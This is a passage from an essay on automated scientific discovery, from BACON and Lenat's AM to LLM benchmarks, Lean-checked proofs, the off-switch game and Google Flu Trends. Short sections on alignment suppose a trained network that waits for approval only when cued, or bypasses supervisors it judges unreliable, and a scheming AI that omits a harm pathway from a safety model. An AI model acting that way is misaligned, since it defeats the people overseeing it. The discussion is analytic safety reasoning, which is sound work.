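| 40° | 29.0° | 29.0° | 28.9° |
| 50° | 35.0° | 35.0° | 35.2° |
| 60° | 40.5° | 40.5° | 40.6° |
| 70° | 45.5° | 45.5° | 45.0° |
| 80° | 50.0° | 50.0° | 47.8° |
| 90° | not given | 54.0° | 48.8° |

The quadratic matches all eight of Ptolemy's values, while the sine law misses one of them by more than two degrees. A held-out test would also favor the quadratic. If it were fitted to the six values other than those for 40 and 70 degrees, it would predict those two exactly, and the sine law would not. BACON.3 couldn't have found the quadratic, but Heeffer notes that an early version of BACON.5 could fit polynomials and should have found it.

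The fit is perfect because of how somebody constructed the table. It starts at 8 degrees and then adds 7.5, 7, 6.5 and so on, and any sequence whose steps shrink by a constant amount follows a quadratic. Ptolemy took measurements with a bronze instrument, and many of his values are close to the truth, but he or a later editor seems to have smoothed them. Heeffer traces this way of computing tables to Babylonian astronomers. Kepler noticed the same regularity in a medieval version by Witelo, and concluded that Witelo had adjusted his measurements to make them orderly.

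The formula therefore describes the arithmetic behind the table, and it is wrong where that arithmetic doesn't match how light behaves. For light skimming the surface, at 90 degrees, it is out by more than five degrees. The error is worse for light going from water into air. Light can retrace its path, so the quadratic implies that a ray hitting the surface from below at 50 degrees will come out into the air at 80. In fact, beyond 48.8 degrees the surface reflects all the light back into the water. The sine law predicts this, since the angle in air would need a sine greater than 1.

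None of this was visible in the table. A researcher would have had to measure the angles again or ask where the numbers came from.

### Eureqa and the physics in its scoring rule

Symbolic regression searches a much wider range of formulas than BACON, which built its laws from ratios, products and straight lines. In its usual form, the computer generates random formulas, scores them against the data, keeps the best, and alters and recombines them over many generations. The best-known example is the program that Michael Schmidt and Hod Lipson described in *Science* in 2009 and released as Eureqa. They gave it data from pendulums and other mechanical systems, and it found formulas for quantities that stay constant as those systems move, such as energy. They claimed that it did this without any prior knowledge of physics.

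A search for constants has to avoid trivial ones, such as sin²x + cos²x, which equals 1 whatever the pendulum does. *Conceptive Artificial Intelligence* (2014) describes Schmidt and Lipson's solution, which was to compare rates of change. A formula that really connects a pendulum's position to its speed implies how much the speed must change when the position changes slightly, and the computer can check this against the data.

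In *Comment on the article "Distilling free-form natural laws from experimental data"*, Hillar and Sommer (2012) argue that this scoring rule already contained the physics. They prove that the published version of the rule for larger systems gives every formula the same score, so Schmidt and Lipson must have used a different one. In the version that Hillar and Sommer think they probably used, formulas for energy score well because of Hamilton's equations, a standard formulation of classical mechanics. If you flip a sign, the rule expresses a special case of Newton's second law.

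The charge seems partly right. For a single pendulum, the rule that Hillar and Sommer reconstructed amounts to requiring that the quantity doesn't change, as any search for a constant must. For a double pendulum, it also requires the terms for each variable and its rate of change to cancel separately, so some of the result comes from physics built into the rule. Hillar and Sommer were guessing at the rule, though, and *Science* rejected their comment. People also helped in a less disputed way by choosing the system's variables, which affected the type of law it found.

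Silviu-Marian Udrescu and Max Tegmark's AI Feynman (2020) used physics more openly, for example by checking that the units in a formula match. Its test set has 120 known equations, mostly from textbooks. Other researchers have applied symbolic regression to a trained neural network instead of directly to measurements.

### Tests in invented worlds

Textbook equations are a poor test for language models, which may remember them. Even unfamiliar research problems don't fully avoid this. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 118 such problems. Claude Opus 5.5 could reproduce 44.1% of the published formulas from a description of the variables, before it saw any data.

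Researchers have therefore invented worlds with different laws. *NewtonBench* (Zheng, Tam and colleagues, 2025) alters twelve known laws of physics, for instance by changing how quickly gravity weakens with distance. The model chooses its own experiments and submits a formula, which counts as correct if it has the right structure, even if its constants are wrong. In the harder tasks, the law is one part of a larger system. GPT-5 succeeded on 72.9% of the 324 tasks but only 29.9% of the hardest ones.

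Even a noise level of 0.0001 cut GPT-5-mini's accuracy by 13–15%. As the noise increased, the model found the right law less often, but its formulas still predicted the data about as well as before. Letting the model run code also lowered its score, from 51.5% to 44.7%. It used the code mostly to fit functions, and Zheng and colleagues suspect that this led it to settle too early on a formula that was good enough.

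Smaller models have since improved. Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration*, report that Muse-Glimmer-30B scores 66.5% on NewtonBench. With software that records each hypothesis and the evidence for and against it, the model scores 72.1%, but still only 16.7% on the hardest tasks. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite stuck to a hypothesis despite recognising contrary evidence in 15.7% of runs without the software and 9.5% with it.

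*DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) requires models to explain their findings, which NewtonBench does not. It has 22 simulated worlds with features such as invisible particles or forces that change over time. The model places test particles, watches them move, and then submits a program that predicts their paths and an explanation in words. To pass, the program must predict with less than 10% error, and the explanation must score at least 0.9 out of 1 from another language model, which marks it using a rubric written by experts. In May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 passed 26.4% of the worlds on one try and half of them within five.

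GPT-5.5 made more accurate predictions than Claude but gave slightly worse explanations. Wiemann and colleagues think it tended to choose a law early and then adjust the numbers in it. Similarly, when Yu and colleagues added their record-keeping software to Gemini-3.7-Flash, the model's prediction error fell by a factor of ten, but its explanation score dropped from 0.54 to 0.51.

Better procedures can help with both. In *EvoSCM*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) made GPT-5.5 maintain several rival causal models of each world, choose experiments for which those models predicted different results, and write down the predictions before seeing the results. This procedure brings each experiment close to a severe test in Mayo's sense. On the benchmark's public worlds, GPT-5.5's pass rate on one try rose from 7.3% to 56.4%, and its explanations improved.

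Huang and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on how reliably a good fit to data indicates a good explanation. They scored formulas for real scientific data on how well the formulas predicted held-out measurements and whether they obeyed constraints taken from the scientific literature. When two models' formulas for the same problem differed in fit, the better-fitting one was also the more scientifically valid in only 53.6% of cases, counting ties as half, compared with the 50% expected by chance. One model's best-fitting formula for a nuclear physics problem contained a resonance peak that doesn't exist.

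They also invented a variation on each published law and let the models investigate it through simulated experiments. GPT-6 recovered the complete hidden law in 42% of cases. For a variation on the Beer–Lambert law, which describes how materials absorb light, all fourteen models recovered the published part, but none found the whole addition.

AI has also found useful new laws, which answers Gillies's objection to BACON. *Can Language Models Discover Scaling Laws?* describes an agent that looked for formulas relating AI models' performance to quantities such as model size and the amount of training data. On every task in the study, its formulas extrapolated more accurately than the ones people had devised, whereas Ptolemy's quadratic extrapolates poorly.

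## Programs that form mathematical concepts and prove theorems

BACON's programmers chose the quantities that went into its tables. Douglas Lenat wrote AM at Stanford University in 1975 to automate the earlier step of deciding what to study. Mathematics suited the attempt because a program can work out its own mathematical examples without experiments. AM had no concept of proof, so its conclusions were all patterns in examples. The AI systems of 2026 prove theorems that mathematicians had failed for decades to prove, and other programs check every step. A checked proof rules out coincidence, but it may not explain why the theorem is true. A theorem about AI systems also may not apply to the ones people build.

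### From sets to prime numbers

*AM* (Lenat, 1976) describes a program that starts with 115 simple concepts, which include sets, lists and equality but not numbers. Each concept has about 25 fields, mostly blank at first, for things like examples, definitions and generalizations. The program uses about 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb, to decide which blank to fill next and how to fill it. According to one heuristic, if ten times as many things fail a condition as satisfy it, a weaker version of the condition might be more interesting.

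AM keeps suggested tasks on an agenda, along with rated reasons for doing each one. The program combines the ratings into a priority for each task, carries out the top task, adds any new suggestions to the agenda and repeats. In the run that Lenat lists task by task, AM went from sets to number theory in about 250 tasks.

| Tasks | What the program did | Familiar name |
|---|---|---|
| 41–43 | Found few pairs of equal collections, so weakened the test for equality | Same size |
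| 44 | Replaced every member of a collection with the symbol T | Numbers |
| 45–47 | Joined two collections of Ts | Addition |
| 57 | Joined one copy of a collection for each member of another | Multiplication |
| 90, 144 | Ran multiplication backwards and pooled the results | Divisors |
| 149–153 | Gathered the numbers with exactly two divisors | Primes |
| 177–181 | Found exactly one way to write each number it tried as a product of primes | Unique factorization |
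| 190–198 | Found that each even number it tried was a sum of primes | Goldbach's conjecture |

For example, joining [T, T] to [T, T, T] makes [T, T, T, T, T], which represents 2 + 3 = 5. By the end AM had about 300 concepts. Lenat estimates that it had produced 25 winners, 100 acceptable concepts, and 60 that were a waste of time.

The last row of the table is less impressive than it looks. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of *two* primes. The definition in Lenat's task list allows any number of primes, which makes the claim trivial, because every even number is a sum of 2s. A footnote suggests that Lenat meant pairs. *Discovery Systems* (Haase, 1987) gives a different account, in which AM added primes and noticed that the results were exactly the even numbers. That can't be right, since 2 + 3 = 5.

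AM also generalized wrongly at task 219, when it looked for multiplications whose result is a perfect square. In the few it found, the numbers being multiplied were squares too, so it treated this as a general rule and merged two of its concepts. The rule is false because 2 × 8 = 16, and neither 2 nor 8 is a square. Lenat remarks that the error did no harm in this run, but AM had only mined a correlation, and an attempt to prove it would have exposed the error at once.

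### Who discovered the numbers?

Everything in number theory depended on task 44, which used an operation called CANONIZE. This operation takes two relations, one weaker than the other, and looks for a transformation that makes whatever satisfied the weaker relation also satisfy the stronger one. For example, the collections [a, b, c] and [x, y, z] have the same size but are not equal. Replacing every member with T makes them equal, because both become [T, T, T].

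Mathematicians often make this kind of move, as when they treat 1/2 and 2/4 as the same fraction, or 3 and 15 as the same hour on a clock. AM made it only once. Haase explains that the code behind CANONIZE could recognise only a few built-in changes to lists, such as reordering or deleting members, and could do nothing more with a list of identical Ts. The program also did not record that [T, T, T] stands for every collection of three things. Lenat supplied that connection when he named the result "Numbers".

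It was a person who already knew what numbers were, not AM, who recognized that the program had discovered *numbers* rather than just a kind of list. The name didn't affect the later steps, since AM went on to produce addition and multiplication from its rows of Ts whatever anyone called them. But people helped in other ways too. Lenat writes that AM got no help from the user in this run, yet his own task list shows the user supplying methods for computing square roots, factorizations and divisors.

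Lenat tested which parts of AM mattered by changing them. When he made it pick at random from the top 20 tasks on its agenda, it still made each major discovery but took about three times as long. When it picked at random from the whole agenda and all concepts started with equal ratings, it was at least a hundred times slower. When he deleted the concept of equality, AM never reached numbers and instead produced dull variations of lists and sets. So the ranking of tasks kept the search manageable, but the starting concepts largely determined what AM could discover.

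### Why AM worked, and why EURISKO was harder

Ritchie and Hanna (1984) used AM to illustrate a general complaint that AI researchers built impressive programs without clearly stating the theory behind them. They found AM's techniques "somewhat obscure". Lenat agreed with the general complaint. He also conceded that AM had really contained about 150 rules, some of them very large blocks of code that he had written up as several rules each.

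Lenat and John Seely Brown then argued that AM had worked because small changes to mathematical code in Lisp, a programming language with mathematical roots, often yield meaningful mathematics. AM's concepts were short Lisp programs, and it made new ones by altering their code. For example, two lists are equal in Lisp if their first members are equal and so are the remainders. Deleting the comparison of first members leaves a test for whether two lists are the same length. Deleting the comparison of remainders instead leaves a test for whether they begin with the same thing, which AM also produced, at task 42. Haase (1986), in *Discovery Systems*, accepts this explanation but considers it incomplete. He points out that multiplication was only one such change away from AM's starting concepts and the divisor operation only five, so an exhaustive search would have found them eventually. He thinks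 the new concepts mattered more, because they gave AM something to focus on.

Lenat and Brown's explanation does well on the intervention question, since it implies that AM's method should fail wherever small changes to the code don't produce meaningful results. Lenat had already run into such a case. AM slowed down as it moved away from its starting concepts because its heuristics didn't suit the new ones, so he built a successor, EURISKO, that could also alter its heuristics. Lenat reports in *EURISKO* that when the program changed good heuristics by AM's method, the results were almost always useless or worse. He then designed a language that split each heuristic into many small labelled parts, and changes to those parts usually produced meaningful results.

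This is decent evidence, though Lenat arrived at the explanation partly by reflecting on the failure, so the explanation accommodates the failure rather than predicting it. There were few independent tests. Dietterich, a computer scientist, called AM a methodological failure because nobody had run the follow-up studies needed to learn why it succeeded and why it stopped.

EURISKO worked in eight areas, including number theory, chip design and games. The journalist George Johnson reports that in 1981, with some help from Lenat, it easily won a tournament of Traveller, a game in which players design fleets of warships. A fleet only has to win under the published rules, so the victory doesn't show that the program had a theory of why its ships won. EURISKO never learned to rewrite its own control code, because every attempt caused bugs.

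Lenat (1983), in *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search*, illustrates the difference between a rule that works and an account of why it works. He imagines a program with three rules for cleaning up acid spills: if the acid is sulphuric, acetic or hydrochloric, use lime. If the lime runs out and the program substitutes lye, the most similar chemical, the cleanup works for acetic and hydrochloric acid but fails for sulphuric acid. Lime both neutralises sulphuric acid and forms a solid that settles out, and the cleanup needs both, but lye forms a product that dissolves. The three rules are equally accurate as long as there is lime, and only a chemist's reasons for them show which will still work with lye.

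### What a proof checker guarantees

AM could only propose conjectures. In October 2026 an OpenAI model settled one, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which complexity theorists had relied on since 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, a logic puzzle with n true-or-false variables and a list of conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". The task is to determine whether all the conditions can be satisfied at once. Trying every combination takes 2ⁿ attempts. The hypothesis is that no method can do fundamentally better, so that for some fixed c above zero, every algorithm takes at least about 2^(cn) steps.

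Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, gives the new algorithm's running time. Apart from a much smaller factor, it is 2 raised to the power

constant × n × (log log n / √log n)

The fraction shrinks towards zero as n grows, so for any positive c the exponent eventually falls below cn, and the hypothesis is false. Anthropic released its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, soon afterwards.

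OpenAI published its proof with a version in Lean, a proof-checking language. You write the definitions, the theorem and the proof in Lean's formal notation, and a small core program checks that each step follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier steps. If the core accepts the proof, the theorem follows from the axioms, unless the core has a bug or somebody has slipped in an extra axiom. The check doesn't depend on the author's skill or honesty, so it is one of the few safeguards in automated research that should work against sabotage as well as honest error.

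Lean also requires details that people skip. Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026) describes how Fortnow used Claude to formalize a well-known proof about randomised algorithms. One step needs n^k × 2^(−n) to be less than 1. With k = 2, that fails when n is 2, 3 or 4, so short inputs need a separate argument. The proof also assumes that a computer can quickly carry out a few simple operations on strings of bits. Nobody doubts this, but proving it in Lean is very laborious.

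The checker can't verify that the formal statement means what people intended. In Lean's mathematical library, for instance, dividing by zero gives zero, which is harmless as long as everyone remembers it. But if a developer defines a system's failure rate as failures divided by tests, Lean will accept a proof that the rate is below 1% for a system that nobody has tested, because 0/0 = 0.

Somebody therefore has to read the definitions. Szeider did this for the new result in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* and found that the Lean statement is correct, although its bound is slightly weaker than the paper's. He also calculated that the algorithm uses brute force on any formula with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. The observable universe contains roughly 2^266 atoms, so the theorem, though true and important, changes nothing for any formula that a computer could store. Fortnow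 predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the method that practical 3-SAT programs already use.

### Proofs that explain

A reader can also check every step of a proof without learning why the theorem is true. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow recalls spending many hours as a graduate student verifying a difficult new proof. When he began to present it, his adviser stopped him and asked for the intuition, but Fortnow had none. He only really understood the result years later, when he and a colleague wrote a different proof.

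AI proofs seem to put more people in this position. Yuen, in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, presumes that an AI proof of one of his favourite open problems is correct, partly because it has a Lean version, but expects to need time to digest it. *Even more on AI and math* describes an AI solution to another researcher's open problem that offered little intuition and went through complications where most people would have looked for a simpler route. After the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, by contrast, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler proofs within days. Their proofs give up the best possible bound for simplicity, and Fortnow recommends O'Donnell's to anyone who wants to understand the argument.

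Woodward's account of explanation doesn't apply directly to mathematics, because nobody can intervene on the number 7 to stop it being prime. The philosopher Mark Steiner suggested a substitute in *Mathematical Explanation* (1978). He argued that an explanatory proof identifies a property that characterises the thing the theorem is about, and shows that the result depends on that property. If you replace the thing with a related one that has a different property, you should be able to use the same proof idea to work out how the result changes.

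At task 155, AM found that all the numbers it knew with exactly three divisors were perfect squares. There are 168 such numbers below a million, and a computer could prove the claim for that range by listing them all. Lean would accept the proof, but it wouldn't explain why the claim is true. A better proof uses the fact that divisors come in pairs. For 12, the pairs are 1 × 12, 2 × 6 and 3 × 4. A number can have an odd number of divisors only if one of them pairs with itself, as 3 does in 3 × 3 = 9, and then the number is a square. This proof covers every number, and it shows that the three was incidental. Numbers with five or seven divisors must be squares too, and numbers that aren't squares must have an even number of divisors.

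Marc Lange, in *Aspects of Mathematical Explanation* (2014), discusses a similar case. If you type the three digits of any row, column or diagonal on a calculator's keypad forwards and then backwards, as in 123321, the resulting number is divisible by 37. Dividing each of the 16 possible numbers by 37 would prove this but leave it looking like a coincidence. The explanation is that the three digits always go up or down in equal steps, a, a + d, a + 2d, so the six-digit number equals 1221 × (91a + 10d), and 1221 is 33 × 37. For Lange, a proof explains a striking result when it traces the striking feature, here that all 16 numbers behave alike, to something the cases have in common.

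Michael Resnik and David Kushner objected in 1987 that whether a proof explains depends on what the reader wants to know. Mathematicians do differ in what interests them, but any reader can learn about numbers with five divisors from the proof about pairs of divisors, and not from the list of 168. Anyone relying on automated research would care about that difference, and a proof checker doesn't measure it.

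### A theorem about agents and a question about networks

Alignment researchers also prove theorems, often of the form "any agent with property P will behave safely". A well-known one comes from *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. In the game, an AI agent is considering an action on someone's behalf. It can act at once, switch itself off, or wait for the person to approve the action or switch the agent off. Here, an agent has property P if it always chooses what it expects to be best for the person and believes the person will approve the action exactly when it would do them good.

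Suppose the agent thinks that the action has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to the person and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the agent waits, the person blocks the bad outcome, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. Whatever the numbers, waiting yields the larger of the action's value and zero, so an agent with P never expects to lose by waiting. Lean could check this in a few lines, and the proof is explanatory because it shows that the agent defers to benefit from what the person knows.

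None of this shows whether a particular trained network has P, and testing the network raises the same problem as the lie detector. The network might wait for approval in all 1,000 of its developers' tests, as P predicts, but only because it has learned to wait whenever its instructions mention a supervisor.

The theorem's reassuring conclusion depended on the assumption that the person never errs. Dropping that assumption from the theory gives a better test. If the person makes the wrong decision with probability e, waiting is worth 0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e. The agent expects 2 from acting at once, so if it wants what is best for the person, it should stop waiting once e exceeds 0.4. Developers could vary the supervisor's error rate and see whether the network's behaviour changes near that point. They might not welcome a positive result, since it would mean that the network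 bypasses supervisors it estimates to be unreliable.

A trained network is a fixed mathematical function, so in principle a checker could verify claims about its outputs. But P is about what the agent believes and wants. To prove that the network has P, rather than test for it, someone would first have to define which patterns among billions of internal numbers count as a belief about the supervisor. If that definition were wrong, the proof would establish something other than P.

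### Guarantees that don't depend on the network's motives

David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues propose a way around this problem in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Developers would write a mathematical model of the part of the world that the AI system affects and specify what must not happen there. A verifier would then have to produce a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in the model, or at least a bound on the probability that it doesn't.

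Suppose a network controls the valve that fills a water tank, and the specification is that the tank never overflows. According to the model, water enters at no more than 5 litres a second and the valve takes at most 4 seconds to close, so at most 20 litres can enter after the order to close. A simple program that overrides the network and orders the valve to close when 20 litres of space remain therefore prevents any overflow. The proof covers every output of the network, including deliberate sabotage, and doesn't require anyone to understand how the network works.

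This is a serious advantage over testing, which only samples the cases. The approach also lets developers use AI systems they don't trust. Finding a proof can be extremely hard, but checking it is routine, so a powerful system could write the proof and a small, well-understood program could check it. In 2024 it was reasonable to doubt that anyone could produce enough formal proofs to make this practical, but the mathematical results of 2026 have greatly weakened that doubt.

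The main objection is that the model of the world may be wrong. If the water pressure rises and 6 litres a second enter the tank, 24 litres arrive before the valve closes and the tank overflows, although the proof contains no mistake. Lenat made a similar point about discovery programs in *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search*. A program that experiments in a simulator built on Newton's laws can never discover relativity, because relativity isn't true in the simulator.

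Supporters can answer that a model need not be exact if it is cautious enough. The engineers could assume up to 10 litres a second, close the valve earlier, and add a sensor that shuts everything down if the flow exceeds that limit. This is a good answer for water tanks, but it is much less convincing for a language model that advises millions of people, where the harm depends on what those people do next. Nobody has equations for what they will do, and a model of their behaviour cautious enough to allow for every possible reaction would rule out almost nothing, leaving hardly any safety claims to prove.

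Sabotage is also possible if AI systems help to write the model, because a scheming system could leave out one way for harm to occur and then supply a valid proof about everything else. People would have to review the model and the specification as carefully as they would have reviewed the proof without a checker. That seems feasible for a valve or a piece of cryptographic software, where engineers know most of what can go wrong, and the approach is most likely to succeed first in such cases.

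## Google Flu Trends and the debate on science without theory

Langley's and Lenat's programs looked for laws and concepts that a person could read. Chris Anderson, then the editor of *Wired* magazine, made a more radical argument in *The End of Theory* (Anderson, 2008), that science can do without laws if it has enough data. A few months later, Google put the idea to a public test with Google Flu Trends, which estimated the amount of flu in the United States from Google searches. A program chose the search terms without using any knowledge of influenza. The estimates were very accurate at first, but they missed the start of the 2009 pandemic and greatly overestimated flu levels in the 2012–13 season.

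### The case for doing without theory

Anderson's main example was Google, which ranked web pages by counting links, without explaining what makes a page good. His scientific example was the biologist Craig Venter, who sequenced DNA from the ocean and found thousands of unknown species but could say almost nothing about how they looked or lived. Anderson wrote that "Correlation is enough" when there is enough data, although scientists learn to look for the mechanism behind a correlation because it may be a coincidence.

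Anderson overstated the case on purpose. His essay quoted Peter Norvig, Google's research director, as saying that people can increasingly succeed without models. In *All we want are the facts, ma'am*, Norvig replied that he had never said this and disagreed with it. According to Norvig, Anderson later told him that he had been "going for a reaction". But other people have defended more careful versions of the argument.

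Seven years earlier, the statistician Leo Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, had divided his profession into two cultures. He estimated that 98% of statisticians assumed a formula for how nature produces the data, estimated the numbers in it and then interpreted them. Breiman complained that people learn about the formula this way, and the formula may be a poor imitation of nature. The other 2% treated nature as a black box and looked for any procedure that predicted well on held-out data. On 5,000 test cases, a single decision tree, which is easy to read, got 12.4% wrong. A "forest" of many trees voting together got 3.4% wrong, but how it reaches its predictions is very hard to follow. Breiman advised going for accuracy first and then trying to understand why the method works.

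One of Breiman's own observations suggests that the understanding may be hard to get. There are about 140,000 ways to choose five variables out of 30, and often many of the resulting equations predict almost equally well but differ on which variables matter. This is a reason not to treat a single fitted equation as an explanation, but an accurate black box has the same problem. In *Causally Colored Reflections on Leo Breiman's "Statistical Modeling"*, Judea Pearl (2020) recalls that he thought Breiman was trying to separate models that describe data from models of the process that generates them, and that he was unhappy with Breiman's emphasis on prediction. Two models can describe the same data equally well and still imply different results if someone intervened.

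Pereira (2009), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data*, summarises an argument he made with Norvig and Alon Halevy that researchers should stop acting as if their goal were elegant theories, and should embrace complexity and rely on data. They were thinking mainly of human language, where later results have supported them. Today's language models learned to translate from text, and they do it far better than programs that linguists wrote by hand.

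Norvig also says that Anderson's claim is most plausible when the data are dense, so that every new case closely resembles some of the old ones. An estate agent with records of a thousand nearly identical flats can price the next one without any theory of housing. The records won't help much if the city builds a railway line through the building's garden.

### How Google chose 45 searches out of 50 million

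American doctors report each week what share of their patients have flu-like symptoms, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes the figures one or two weeks later. Google wanted to estimate them within a day. Its engineers counted how often people made each of the 50 million most common searches every week from 2003 to 2008, and used a program to find the searches that rose and fell with the CDC's figures.

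The program had 128 weeks of official figures for each of nine regions. For every search and region, it fitted a line to 96 of the weeks, predicted the other 32, and repeated this with different weeks held out until it had predicted every week. In all, it fitted 450 million models. The program then ranked the searches by their average correlation with the official figures. The engineers added up the highest-ranking searches and found that the total predicted best when it included the top 45.

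The final model was a straight line relating the log-odds that a doctor's visit involved flu-like illness to the log-odds that a search was among the 45. The log-odds of a proportion p is ln(p/(1 − p)). The engineers fitted the line to 1,152 data points, one for each of the 128 weeks in each of the nine regions. Akaike's criterion would not have revealed a problem, because it doesn't account for how many candidates a program has rejected.

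The engineers had also reserved 42 later weeks of data for a final test. In those weeks, the model's estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the official figures, and no region's correlation was below 0.92. All 45 searches seemed to concern flu or related illnesses, but the top 100 also included searches about high-school basketball, which Americans play in winter. By Google's own account, the basketball searches ranked too low to make the top 45, though critics later wrote that the company had removed them.

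### What it missed and what it exaggerated

In April 2009 a new strain of flu, H1N1 or "swine flu", reached the United States, but Google's estimates stayed near their normal level for the time of year. *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* (Olson, Konty and colleagues, 2013) compared the estimates with official figures over ten seasons. The last column of the table shows Google's estimate of the total rise in flu-like illness above its usual level in each outbreak, as a percentage of the official total.

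| Outbreak | Official peak | Google's peak | Google's total rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2009, United States | 2.7% | 1.5% | 3% |
| Spring 2009, New York* | 14.3% | 1.4% | 2% |
| Autumn 2009, United States | 7.7% | 7.1% | 74% |
| Winter 2012–13, United States | 6.1% | 10.6% | 268% |

*Official figures are for the city's emergency departments, and Google's are for the state.

In *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (2011), Cook, Conrad and colleagues at Google and the CDC looked for the reason. Searches about complications of flu and their symptoms, such as the misspelled "pnumonia", made up 48% of the search volume in the original model, while searches about the symptoms of flu itself made up only 8%. In ordinary winters this didn't matter, because all of these searches rose together. During the pandemic, "symptoms of flu" continued to track the official figures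 closely, but "symptoms of pneumonia" and "symptoms of bronchitis" fell well short. Someone who had asked why "pnumonia" tracked flu might have worried about a strain that led fewer people to search for pneumonia.

Cook and colleagues still concluded that the model had performed well, partly because its correlation with the official figures over the whole pandemic was 0.91. Olson and colleagues object that correlation doesn't measure whether the estimates are the right size. If the true figures are 2%, 4% and 6% and the estimates are 1.0%, 1.1% and 1.2%, the correlation is perfect, but anyone relying on the estimates would miss the epidemic.

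In September 2009, Google replaced the model with one that used about 160 search queries, with queries about flu symptoms making up most of the search volume. The new model tracked that autumn's wave closely at the national level. But from August 2011 to September 2013, its estimates were too high in 100 of 108 weeks. In the winter of 2012–13, they also peaked three weeks late, and because the official figure was already falling by then, they reached more than double that figure.

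Google's changes to its own website are a more likely cause of the overestimates than news coverage. News coverage may have led healthy people to search for flu, but the overestimates lasted for two years, and earlier flu scares hadn't had this effect. In 2011 Google began to suggest related searches, and in 2012 it began to show possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as "fever". Searches for flu treatments, and for how to tell flu from a cold, rose and fell with the model's errors, which fits this explanation. Outsiders couldn't test it properly because Google never published the full list of searches. In Woodward's terms, Google had intervened on a cause of searching that its model didn't include as a variable.

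### Luck and winter

The obvious diagnosis is that 50 million candidates were too many for 1,152 data points. That is partly right, and the arithmetic shows which part. Suppose that none of the searches had anything to do with flu and that each varied at random. Zhang (2015), in *Spherical Cap Packing Asymptotics and Rank-Extreme Detection*, proves that if someone compares a large number p of unrelated series with n independent observations, the best correlation will almost certainly be no higher than about

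√(1 − p^(−2/(n − 2)))

This limit is also close to what the best series will typically reach.

| Independent observations | Best of 1,000 series | Best of 50 million series |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.73 | 0.93 |
| 128 | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| 1,152 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

With 128 independent weeks, the best of 50 million useless searches would have a correlation of about 0.5. A single search chosen in advance would reach that correlation by luck less than once in a hundred million tries. *Challenges of Big Data Analysis* (2013) adds that combinations of several irrelevant variables can also match a target well.

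Google's model, though, had an average correlation of 0.90 in the weeks used to build it, far above 0.5. But the weeks were not independent, because a week of heavy flu usually follows another. If the correlation between one week and the next is 0.85 in both series, a standard approximation puts the effective number of observations at 128 × (1 − 0.85²)/(1 + 0.85²), or about 21. The best useless search would then reach a correlation of roughly 0.9. Counting all nine regions adds less independent information than it seems to, because they have winter at the same time.

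Even so, luck can't explain the 0.97 on the final test. There is no reason to expect a search term that matched four winters by accident to match the fifth. Searches for basketball follow the calendar, so they would pass any held-out test that consisted of another winter. The word "pretend" passed the lie detector's held-out test in the same way. To separate flu from winter, Google needed an outbreak in another season, and its data had none until 2009. Testing fewer search terms would have reduced the accidental matches but not the seasonal ones.

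The computer scientist Cristian Calude and the mathematician Giuseppe Longo make a more general argument in *The Deluge of Spurious Correlations in Big Data* (2017). They use theorems showing that any large enough collection of data must contain regular patterns, whatever the data are about. For example, if nine weeks are marked high or low for flu in any way, some three equally spaced weeks will have the same mark. (Eight weeks can avoid this: high, low, low, high, high, low, low, high.) Bigger databases must contain longer patterns, even if the data come from coin tosses. Calude and Longo conclude that most correlations in very large databases are spurious, and that data mining can enrich the scientific method but not replace it.

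Calude and Longo are right that a huge database doesn't make the patterns in it meaningful. But the theorems guarantee very little at realistic sizes. You would need 1,132 weeks of data, or almost 22 years, to be certain of finding six equally spaced weeks with the same mark. Zhang's formula is much more worrying in practice. Calude and Longo's "most" also covers all the patterns a database could contain, so it doesn't measure how likely a particular correlation is to be spurious after it has predicted new data.

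### Repairing the estimates

Google offered Flu Trends as a supplement to official surveillance, but most critics judged it on its own, and by that standard it did badly. Yang, Santillana and Kou (2015), in *Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO*, compared it with simply repeating last week's official figure. Google's typical error was 2.2 times as large as that method's from 2009 to 2015, and 4.5 times as large in the 2012–13 season.

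Their own method, ARGO, combines searches with past official figures. Every week it refits to the previous two years of data and drops searches that have stopped helping, using on average 14 of the 100 available. Its error was about 40% smaller than the error from repeating last week's figure. Preis and Moat (2014) similarly found in *Adaptive nowcasting of influenza outbreaks using Google searches* that adding Google's estimates to past official data reduced the error on new weeks by between 16.0% and 52.7%. In *Advances in nowcasting influenza-like illness rates using search query logs*, Google's own team (Lampos, Miller and colleagues, 2015) acknowledged the failure of 2012–13 and improved the model partly by giving it past official figures.

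The fullest defence is *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends* (Kandula and Shaman, 2019). Kandula and Shaman point out that the CDC revises its figures for weeks as late reports come in, so the fair comparison is with the preliminary figures that officials had at the time. Google's estimates were still less accurate than those figures. But when Kandula and Shaman corrected each estimate using the previous three weeks of data from both sources, the mean squared error fell by 44% overall and by 80% in 2012–13, and the corrected estimates were more accurate than the preliminary figures. Google had already stopped publishing estimates in August 2015, without giving a reason.

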